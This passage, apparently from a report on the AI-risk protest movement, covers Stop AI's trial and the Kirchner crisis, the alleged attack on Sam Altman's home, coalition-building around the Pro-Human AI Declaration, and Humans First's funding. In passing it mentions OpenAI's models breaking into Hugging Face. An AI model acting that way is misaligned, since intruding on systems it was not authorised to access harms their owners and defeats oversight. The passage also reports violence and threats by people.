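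Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco, in June 2026. She relied on the necessity defence, which excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent something worse. Stuart Russell, who had signed the open letters, testified for her. The jury convicted her of four misdemeanours. The judge dismissed one conviction, for interference with a business, on free speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She began serving the time on 14 August, and credits reduced the sentence to seven days.

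David Krueger of Evitable said that Kaufmyn "could go down in history as the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety for a cause. The jurors could have believed everything Russell told them and still doubted that a padlock on OpenAI's door would prevent harm from AI, so the verdict does not prove that they thought AI was safe.

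The trial did little to increase Stop AI's support. About 20 supporters came to a press conference on the day it was due to start, and only one news outlet sent a reporter. International media covered Kaufmyn's jailing, but by then the group had begun to move its demonstrations from OpenAI to City Hall. Kaufmyn said legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies", a view ControlAI would share.

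Stop AI had meanwhile antagonised people who agreed with it about the danger. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah chairs the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Two months later a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Transformer also reports that Stop AI criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky online, although he too wants AI development stopped.

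Emile Torres, a well-known critic of effective altruism, was one of the group's most prominent supporters. Earlier that year, Torres had warned that people in the AI safety community might start to talk about using force, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. Months later, the first serious alarm of this kind concerned a founder of the group. Torres denounced the founder's alleged actions.

### November 2025

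Reichstadter told Morgan that he had left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, though Stop AI later said it had removed him. Many reports credit Stop AI with his 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, but it began on 1 September, after he had gone. The break can't have been complete, because he spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference the following June, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group.

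The members then elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. Stop AI had marched behind a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". Hall wanted to talk about more than extinction, because he thought people who became too frightened "just kind of shut down". Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat and stormed out of a planning meeting in November.

What happened next comes mainly from Stop AI, whose statement the forum user posted with WIRED's report:

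- Earlier in the week of the lockdown, Kirchner allegedly assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. Goldman identifies the member as Hall.
- Kirchner also made statements renouncing nonviolence, according to the group. A friend recalled him saying, the last time they met, that he was finished with it and that it was too late for nonviolence, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal article.
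- Other members met Kirchner later on the day of the alleged assault. They say he accepted responsibility and agreed to admit publicly what he had done. The group kept the money from him, expelled him and told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety.
- Members last heard from him on the evening of Thursday 20 November.
- On Friday morning they found his home in West Oakland unlocked, with no sign of him. They warned security staff at the major AI companies.
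- Shortly before 11 a.m. that day, police received a call about a man who allegedly intended to harm people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. It circulated pictures of him and advised anyone leaving to take off their badge and avoid clothes with the company's logo.

Accounts differ on how serious the threat was. According to Goldman, callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". A police scanner recording included an allegation that he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. It said the man Kirchner had assaulted feared that Kirchner might get a weapon, but the members who met Kirchner afterwards did not think he had one or could get one. OpenAI's security team also saw no sign of an active threat. Hours before the lockdown, Kirchner had posted online that he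 was no longer part of Stop AI. He has not given his own account of the events.

Nobody in Stop AI had seen him by June 2026. At the June press conference, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch. Omni reported that his whereabouts were still unknown that summer. None of these reports mentions criminal charges against him.

Stop AI handled the crisis better than its critics might have expected. It had an elected leader and was willing to expel a founder within days, so it avoided the paralysis that Freeman described in groups with no recognised authority. It also made an embarrassing secret public almost at once. City Journal, which argued that the movement's ideas could give a violent man a moral excuse, credited the group with alerting the police. The group's statement was less careful in tone, ending "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which one reader thought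 badly misjudged on a day when OpenAI's employees feared for their safety.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that five months later, early on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. They say that less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, and Goldman reports that he tried to break the glass doors with a chair. Nobody was hurt. Moreno-Gama, then 20, had travelled from Texas, where he studied at a community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria.

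The authorities say he was carrying a document containing warnings of "impending extinction" and threats against AI executives. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) quotes a passage in which he allegedly wrote that he must lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. State prosecutors charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, among other offences, and he could face life in prison. Federal prosecutors added charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm.

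He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" on AI and had acted during a mental health crisis (quoted in WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026)). In July she told the court that he had been in acute psychosis. He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not yet seeking it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

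Both protest groups had some contact with him online, and both said he had never been a member. PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but someone had flagged one as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore said that the server belonged to the global network and that he had taken no further steps towards volunteering for her organisation.

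Several months before the attack, according to Stop AI, he introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The answer was a firm yes, and he stopped posting.

These are the groups' own accounts, and both had an interest in minimising the connection. Even if the accounts are complete, PauseAI's vetting could do little, because its rules apply to people who carry a sign or take on a role, while anyone can join a public chat. Stop AI's ban on violent talk may also have had a drawback, since it ended the conversation before anyone could find out why Moreno-Gama was asking. Nobody in either group seems to have known him at all, whereas Kirchner's colleagues knew Kirchner well enough to raise the alarm.

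### Whether talk of extinction radicalises people

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blamed the movement's language. She told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric could radicalise "young, anxious followers" without explicitly calling for violence, and that nobody should be surprised if someone who keeps hearing that extinction is imminent does something extreme. She cited Yudkowsky's warnings and a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time may be left, though she accepted that Elmore never advocates violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had made a similar argument after Kirchner disappeared.

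Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence and has written a book on anti-technology extremism, thought critics were conflating very different groups. He thought people who want to destroy technology by force have little in common with groups that ask for regulation or a pause, and that it would be wrong to blame an attack on the mere existence of those groups. He was more worried about what happens when governments ignore them. The Luddites, he said, objected to how employers introduced machines and turned to violence only after nobody listened.

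The two positions partly overlap, since fear could make some people desperate and indifference could make them more so. But Weiss-Blatt wants campaigners to tone down their warnings, while Lubrano wants officials to respond to them.

Neither can prove much from these cases. Moreno-Gama's alleged writings support Weiss-Blatt, because they repeat the movement's central fear. However, his lawyer says he was psychotic, and Stop AI described Kirchner's behaviour as volatile and erratic, so illness or distress may explain more than ideas do. A great many people have heard the same warnings and hurt nobody. Weiss-Blatt is talking about a vulnerable few, so this does not refute the argument, but it makes the warnings' effect very hard to measure.

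Some of the violence had no obvious connection to extinction. In the same month as the attack on Altman's home, a gunman fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis politician's house and left a note that read "no data centers". In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and graffiti there included a call to burn data centres. Softer talk about superintelligence would probably not have prevented either crime. These cases fit Lubrano's theory somewhat better, though he would need to show that attacks become rarer where governments do respond.

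If campaigners are right about the danger, they can hardly stop mentioning it because a few listeners may react badly. They can choose how to talk about it, as Hall did when he moved away from banners about everyone dying. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders after the crisis, thought nonviolent protest was a safeguard because it gave people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible and supports having groups that frightened people can join, although Kirchner already had such a group and had helped to found it.

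### New alliances and a return to direct action

While Stop AI was recovering, PauseAI found a new partner in Britain. Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025 with Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. They want citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people, to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops. Lurken thought both sides of the argument between AI safety and AI ethics had good points and had to work together.

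In February 2026 the groups marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer reports an estimated 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. By either count it was the biggest protest about AI in Britain up to then. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. An academic who had beaten Apple in court spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because they thought AI companies were stealing their work.

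Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". As in other loose coalitions, people could march together without agreeing on which fear was most important.

Events later in the year brought in far more people than the march had. Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, then jumped to 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation. The figures come from an October article that Formosa Deportiva republished and that srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* attributes to the Guardian. By then PauseAI had groups in 17 countries. Not everyone who signs up becomes an active member, but Joseph Miller, who runs the British branch, said that handing out leaflets in Brixton had never been so easy.

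Groups that care little about superintelligence also grew. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity that campaigns against data centres, rose from 400 names to 4,000.

Some of the new activists wanted to do more than march. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for about two hours in August before they were removed. The Turkish report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı* describes how a member of Pull the Plug interrupted an AI event in London in September. She warned of a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade, and then of data centres causing drought. A clip of the interruption received 153,000 likes on Instagram.

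The following month four members disrupted a hotel dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, had never taken direct action before. She had joined after the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation, and said she wanted to show people that they were not powerless. Others in the group had protested with the climate groups Extinction Rebellion or Just Stop Oil. By then Pull the Plug had about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry.

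Fournes called such tactics "extremely counterproductive". He predicted "an immune response" from the public and thought AI companies would use the chance to portray the whole movement as criminal. The dispute resembled PauseAI's earlier disagreement with Stop AI, but Pull the Plug was a separate organisation, so Fournes could not expel its members. He could criticise its methods and still march with it. Judging whether he is right about the public requires research on the radical flank effect. The video's 153,000 likes do not settle the matter, because viewers who disliked it had no equivalent button.

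By the end of the year the two groups were leading separate marches in London. PauseAI's British branch held one on 21 November to demand a pause. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) puts the turnout at roughly 1,000, while Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports hundreds. The marchers Yeni Şafak interviewed talked mostly about extinction.

Pull the Plug's "March Against the Machines" followed on 5 December and also drew hundreds of people, according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reports that more than 30 organisations supported it, including Amnesty International UK, Black Lives Matter UK and Extinction Rebellion. The group had advertised the march on its website, *Let People Control AI*, with complaints about surveillance,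 copyright theft, misinformation and environmental damage, and did not mention extinction.

Press reports of the December march do not list PauseAI among the partners, though none names all 30. The two groups may have drifted apart over tactics, or found that each could attract people the other could not. The two marches together probably drew more people than the joint one in February, as Gerlach would have hoped. But turnout might have risen however the groups had organised, after such an alarming summer.

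## The Pro-Human AI Declaration: a coalition of left and right drafted behind closed doors

A few weeks before PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in London, the Future of Life Institute tried to build a much broader alliance. In January 2026 it gathered about 90 union officials, religious leaders, progressive organisers, conservative commentators and AI campaigners in a New Orleans hotel. They agreed on principles called the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the institute published on 4 March. The first signers included Steve Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America, a group that had pressed Bernie Sanders to run for president.

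### The meeting in New Orleans

The fullest account of the meeting is *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), a Verge report. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, invited the guests, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it.

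Nguyen reported that the guest list was still private. However, an event page from the Future of Life Institute has short biographies of about 100 people, including staff of the institute and of the firm that ran the event. Their employers include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, MIRI, PauseAI US and the Center for AI Safety. The page may include people who did not attend.

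Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, almost certainly by mistake. The event page and the Future of Life Institute's original text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), give 26–28 January. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a public petition supporting that text, dates the document to 28 January. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that signed the declaration, has the earlier date on its website, but only because it reprinted the opening of Nguyen's article.

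According to the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the declaration at several workshops, then met in New Orleans to ratify it. There had also been a trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration but could not get to New Orleans. Pplware's *Líderes mundiais assinam nova Declaração Pró-Humana sobre a IA* says the institute brought the participants together and facilitated the drafting.

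Richardson, who took part, gives the meeting a larger role. Richardson recalls in *Keep the Future Human* that Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, opened by asking the group to identify principles and produce a declaration by the end. Sessions followed on wealth and power, on human dignity, and on freedom and privacy, which became three of the declaration's five themes. Both accounts can be right if participants were revising a draft. The draft on the event page is nearly identical to the final text, but the institute may have updated the page afterwards, so it is hard to tell how much the participants changed.

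The group then approved the principles. Even the least popular had the support of 94% of those present, which would mean about five objectors in a room of 90, few enough to satisfy the Clamshell Alliance's 90% rule. Nguyen does not say which principle this was.

Nobody from an AI company was invited. This was a sharp change from the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar, in California, where more than 100 prominent people in technology drew up 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and people from Google, Intel and Apple endorsed those principles. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that leaving the industry out was "a very deliberate design choice", because companies' views tend to dominate any meeting they attend, owing to their size and money. Aguirre said that former colleagues now ran corporations racing to build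 human-level AI, and that the American government, which could have restrained them, was backing them instead.

People with the power to follow the Asilomar principles had signed them, though that did not prevent the race Aguirre described. None of the groups that ratified the New Orleans text could delay a model's release, so they had to persuade governments to do it.

### What the declaration asks for

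The declaration has 33 principles, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign had a single demand. The principles are grouped under five headings, which cover human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, the protection of childhood and relationships, personal freedom, and the accountability of AI companies. AFP counted 34 principles in a report published in Dawn, and others have repeated that number. It probably comes from the draft, which listed a principle about honest descriptions of AI systems twice.

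Some of the declaration's principles are precise enough for a legislator to work with. They would bar AI systems from becoming legal persons and governments from bailing out AI corporations. They would also require companies to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and to test chatbots before release to see whether they make users more suicidal. Other principles are less precise than they sound. The declaration calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause "catastrophic harm", for instance, without specifying how much harm counts as catastrophic.

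Many of the rest are broad enough for left and right to read differently. Few signers have explained their own readings, so the ones below are plausible rather than confirmed.

| Principle | How a conservative might read it | How a progressive might read it |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI "should be shared broadly" | Well-paid jobs in a growing economy | Higher taxes on AI companies and more public spending |
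| No monopolies that "imperil entrepreneurship" | Small firms need protection from favoured giants | The government should break up the largest companies |
| AI must not curtail speech or religious practice | Technology companies must not suppress conservative or religious opinions | Governments must not use AI to watch protesters and minorities |
| AI must be free from "authoritarian interests" | Keep the Chinese Communist Party out | Keep AI from strengthening an overbearing government at home |

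Some signers publicly gave very different reasons for supporting the declaration. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. Ekō asks people to sign the same declaration to stop billionaires from risking everything "to make the rich even more filthy rich". The clean food movement of the nineteenth century also held together with members who had different reasons for joining.

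The declaration omits some contested subjects and covers others only briefly. It does not mention China or data centres, or specify which public body would enforce the rules. Joe Allen of the campaign group Humans First, who attended, told Nguyen that people quickly agreed AI should never have sole control of lethal autonomous weapons, but the published text explicitly rules out only AI that can control weapons of mass destruction. The declaration also gives little attention to work. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the largest American union federation, added its own statement asking for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI.

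One principle covers superintelligence and repeats, almost word for word, the conditional ban in the institute's October 2025 statement. Another is stricter, opposing any AI designed so that it can "autonomously self-improve", with no exception for a future consensus. Many campaigners expect superintelligence to arrive through recursive self-improvement, so this principle could permanently block the main route to it. It might even cover current practice. Aguirre told the meeting that Anthropic's model Claude could already write and improve its own code, though a company would presumably answer that its engineers were still in charge.

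The word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration. That must have made it easier to sign for people who worry about children or jobs and find talk of the end of the world off-putting. It also makes it surprising that ControlAI, which campaigns only on extinction risk, endorsed a text that is mostly about other concerns. An endorsement takes little staff time, so the group may have seen no conflict.

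### Who signed, and who did not

The press release and the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a page that also lists the signers, show an unusually wide range.

| Part of the coalition | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | American Federation of Teachers; SAG-AFTRA (actors); AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Randi Weingarten |
| Religious groups | Congress of Christian Leaders; G20 Interfaith Forum Association | Walter Kim, National Association of Evangelicals |
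| Conservatives | Institute for Family Studies | Steve Bannon; the broadcaster Glenn Beck |
| Progressives and Democrats | Progressive Democrats of America; Public Citizen | Ralph Nader; Susan Rice |
| AI risk campaigners and researchers | ControlAI; PauseAI; Evitable | Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell |
| Critics of the technology industry | Center for Humane Technology; Tech Oversight Project | Meredith Whittaker, Signal Foundation |

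The institute at first told The Verge that the AFL-CIO itself had signed. The signer was actually the separate Tech Institute, and The Verge had to publish a correction.

The declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has since listed 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. The number of organisations is less meaningful than it seems, because any organisation can apply through an online form. An earlier version of the list included a travel website and a music business, and several names appeared twice. The most striking later signatory was Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's AI division. The organisers accepted his signature, although they had kept the industry out of the drafting.

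No organisation is on record as refusing to sign. The ACLU and the Heritage Foundation both had staff on the event page, but neither was on that earlier list of organisations. They may have objected to the text, never reached a decision, or have a policy of not signing joint statements. People could also sign without committing their employers. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and four people from the Center for AI Safety signed, but neither organisation was on the list.

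Others signed with reservations. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on giving people more control over their data, wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy. Signing the original text meant agreeing only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a signature does not show that a group accepts all 33.

### Whether the closed doors were justified

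The usual argument for private negotiation is that people speak more frankly and concede more when their own side isn't watching. A Heritage researcher who is seen looking for common ground with the ACLU may have to explain it to colleagues and donors before the talks have produced anything. In New Orleans, privacy gave such people time to find out whether they could agree.

Participants' accounts are consistent with this but do not prove it. Allen said political tensions never entirely disappeared, but was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed. Javorsky kept hearing people say that they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got AI wrong. But quick agreement could also mean that secrecy was unnecessary, since few conservatives would get into trouble for opposing legal personhood for chatbots. There was no public meeting of the same people to compare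 with the private one. Nguyen's interviewees had also agreed to talk, and she quotes only supporters of the declaration.

The argument for frank talk also does not explain why the institute kept the guest list from the guests. It may have feared that some would stay away if they knew who else was coming, or that their allies would press them not to come. Only the institute knew who would be there, so guests could not consult one another about the draft beforehand.

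This could make readers suspect that a wealthy organisation used other people's names to promote its own programme. The institute chose the guests, ran the drafting and wrote the preamble on behalf of "a remarkably broad coalition". In the January version, the institute's name is under the preamble, followed by the line about agreeing with "the spirit". The website leaves out both, so a visitor could easily assume that the signers wrote the preamble together and accept every word below it. The principle on superintelligence is the institute's own, nearly unchanged. The institute also makes grants, and the list doesn't show which signers receive them.

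In the press release, the institute also announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million to promote the declaration. The campaign was called "Protect What's Human" and covered Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, the institute can't campaign for candidates, but advertisements that make voters care about an issue can still affect an election.

Several facts count against the suspicion. The institute put its name on the press release and never hid that it had convened the meeting. Bannon, Beck and Rice had already signed its 2025 statement, so they knew what it wanted on superintelligence. The declaration also gives far more space to children, families, privacy and corporate power than an organisation best known for warning about catastrophe would probably have chosen alone. The institute had a lot of control over the agenda, but there is no evidence that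 it deceived anyone about its aims. It could have removed much of the doubt by publishing the successive drafts without saying who made the changes.

Javorsky accepted that agreement among a roomful of activists does not show what the public thinks, and said "you have to actually validate those with real people". In the institute's survey of 1,004 likely voters, 80% preferred its approach, including 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters. But the question was lopsided, because one option combined human control with protection for children, privacy and accountable companies, while the other emphasised speed and avoiding heavy rules. In a separate question on superintelligence, 69% supported the conditional ban, one of the lowest levels of support for any principle tested, and 9% opposed it. The survey took place on 19 and 20 February, more than three weeks after the meeting, so it could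 help promote the text but not influence what participants ratified.

The coalition does not seem to have lost much trust by meeting in secret. Participants described the meeting to Nguyen in time for the launch, so outsiders had little left to uncover. According to Dawn, critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would help China. Opening the meeting would not have answered them, because they object to the institute's opinions.

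Weingarten hoped the coalition would make politicians nervous. She told Nguyen that her union could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by itself, and could do more alongside other unions, churches and allies on the right. Allen was more sceptical of organised effort. He told the participants that nobody could "engineer a pro-human movement" with money or media, and that they could only inspire one.

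### The Pro-Human Assembly and the Sanders–Casar bill

The institute brought the left and right together again on 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Nearly 300 people attended the all-day Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Ashley Judd took part, as did parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

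Bannon spoke directly after Sanders, but the two did not appear together. Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the "tech oligarchs"* (2026) reports that Sanders's spokesperson had said the two did not want to share the stage and were not coordinating, though the article wrongly identifies them as the organisers. The precaution shows that politicians still saw a risk in being associated with the other side, which lends some support to the case for meeting privately in January.

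Both men attacked the power of technology executives. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said citizens would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs". They disagreed about China, which the declaration had left out. Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American AI labs and stop all exchange of chips and knowledge. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that he wanted to "quarantine" the technology from the Communist Party before turning to regulation at home.

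A president could combine the two policies by restricting chips to push Beijing towards a treaty, but Bannon was not offering to lift the quarantine in return for one. The disagreement also weakened the coalition's reply to its opponents' strongest argument. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had argued that weekend that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and Sanders and Bannon could not give him the same answer.

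Sanders used the assembly to announce a bill he was preparing with Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence, which the declaration would allow once scientists and the public are satisfied. It would also pause other advanced development, which the declaration does not propose. A conservative could therefore sign the declaration and oppose the bill without contradiction.

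Before the declaration existed, a conservative columnist who had worked on a book with Glenn Beck anticipated this difficulty in Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*. The columnist agreed with Sanders about lost jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies but, being reluctant to support new regulation, expected to disagree with him about solutions. The columnist noted that Sanders had so far said only that Congress must act. The bill later proposed a regulator and a ban.

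Casar said at the assembly that "we are closer than ever to breaking the dam" on AI protections. Johnson said he supported guardrails but thought companies should police their own safety. The House was preparing to vote on a much narrower bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, meant to shield households from the electricity costs of data centres. Politicians from both parties could support the bill without deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence.

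### A separate coalition with a similar name

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is separate from the group that signed the declaration, though the two overlap. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its five co-founders include Aguirre and the coalition's chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, who signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute. Its steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and the Montreal AI institute Mila.

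Supporting the declaration takes only a signature, but the coalition expects its members to work together. They plan to coordinate policy, design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", test campaign messages, create demand for better products and help countries other than the United States and China cooperate. Van Dyke and Amos would call this a close coalition and, as they would expect, its leadership is narrower, with no union, church or conservative group on the steering committee.

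## Humans First and the disclosure of who funds a campaign

Joe Allen was helping to start Humans First, which the Center for AI Safety was setting up and financing with a loan, when he told the New Orleans meeting that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement with money. The group launched in March 2026 as an alliance of left and right. It had become a conservative organisation by the end of April, and its opponents were calling it a left-wing front by July.

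### How the group began

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account. Allen, who covered technology for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, met two leaders of the center, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, in 2025. They began to discuss a popular movement that summer, and Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in California in January 2026.

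The center's staff then asked around for someone to lead the conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another AI safety group, suggested Amy Kremer. She had been an early leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing populist movement of 2009, and co-founded Women for Trump. She also helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but did not join the attack. Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the progressive half.

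In its first campaign, Humans First asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies and their large investors. Spitfire News reports that Anthropic was on the list. This counts against the idea that the group was created to serve Anthropic, an accusation critics often make against groups with links to effective altruism.

### What it disclosed, and when

Organisers disclosed the group's origins when reporters asked. At a town hall in a Manhattan church that March, one told Spitfire News that the center had incubated the group. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist for the group, confirmed this in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* and said the center had also provided an initial loan, which the group would repay from donations.

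Both reports appeared after an opponent had published much of the story. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel named Zhang and Agarwal as the incorporators and complained that the group's website did not mention them. An "astroturf" campaign is one that an organisation has created to look like a spontaneous popular movement. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared the article during the town hall, and his post received more than 21 million views. Because Schachtel published first, it is impossible to know whether Humans First would have volunteered the information. Anyone could have looked up the incorporation papers, but few people do that before going to a meeting.

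The group's funding is still only partly explained. Kremer told Transformer in August that the group had not repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was. The group did not answer a question about other funders. Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances, had given the center more than $10.5 million by early 2024, according to Transformer, which discloses that it has the same main funder. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and that her group had taken no money from him. No direct gift from him to the group has come to light, but some of the money the center lent could have come from his earlier donations, and outsiders cannot trace it.

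Press accounts became less accurate as the group became better known. By July, E&E News' *The right rises against data centers* was calling Humans First "the group she founded". In September, one of the group's advisers was more candid, saying in FOX 13's *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Box Elder County* that it had started as an AI safety organisation.

### The end of the bipartisan experiment

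A month after the Manhattan town hall, Humans First announced that Kremer would be its chair and that it would work only with conservatives. According to the press release, the group's progressive staff would "spin out into their own organization". The Dossier quoted the release as proof that it had been right.

Kremer gave a practical explanation, telling the Washington Examiner that the idea was great in theory but that left and right speak and work too differently. She also thought activists would not trust a leader with official ties to the other side. Her account fits the distinction Van Dyke and Amos draw between loose and close coalitions. But in Transformer's view, the attacks from Sacks and others played a significant part, because President Trump has a record of distrusting groups that are friendly with Democrats. The timing supports that view. The group had been public for less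 than two months, which is little time to learn that left and right can't work together, and the attacks had begun only a month earlier.

The split also led Allen, who had helped to conceive the group, to leave because he wanted a nonpartisan movement. He told Transformer that nonpartisanship might be a pipe dream, but that he had never been shy about "hitting the pipe". McCoy helped to set up the progressive organisation and then left as well. It had still not launched in August.

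Kremer hired six advisers and staff, many of whom had worked for Trump or been active in his movement. In May she and Bannon were among more than 60 Trump allies who signed a letter asking the president to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Humans First then turned to the construction of data centres, which worried many more voters.

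### The protests of 18 July

In June, Humans First had rallies planned for at least 13 places, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) reported 142 protests in 42 states on the day. The group had no national headcount, but there are a few local figures, including one from a hostile eyewitness in Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*.

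| Place | Protesters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial County, California | About 50 | Reuters, from an organiser |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | More than 30 | Transformer |
| Charles Town, West Virginia | 12 to 15 | Lexington Institute |
| Atlanta, Georgia | About a dozen | Reuters, from a volunteer |
| Tyler, Texas | About a dozen | Reuters |

If these five places were typical, a little over 3,000 people took part nationwide. This is a rough guess because it relies on a small, non-random sample. Organisers in Atlanta and some rural areas said they had hoped for a higher turnout, while the group's spokesman, Chris Barron, said he was thrilled.

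Some of the protesters wanted stricter limits on data centers than Humans First did. The crowd in Kenilworth wanted construction to stop immediately, but a version of Humans First's protest website said "We do not support a national data center moratorium", and Kremer opposed the kind of moratorium New York had just adopted. Most of the protesters Transformer met in Kenilworth knew little about Humans First except its name.

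### Whether it was a left-wing front

Five days later Fox News published *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* (Schmad, 2026), which reported that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists. Townhall went further and said these people were "behind" the group. It quoted Tylor Budowich, founder of the Innovation Council, who called the group a front meant to divide conservatives and said it served America's adversaries.

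Budowich had an interest in the matter. Macias (2026) reported that Innovation Council Action planned to spend more than $100 million on the midterm elections, supporting candidates who favour deregulation and opposing those who want stricter AI rules. Sacks championed the group, and Transformer identifies Schachtel as one of the group's policy advisers. The accusation came largely from one side of a lobbying fight, although that does not make it false.

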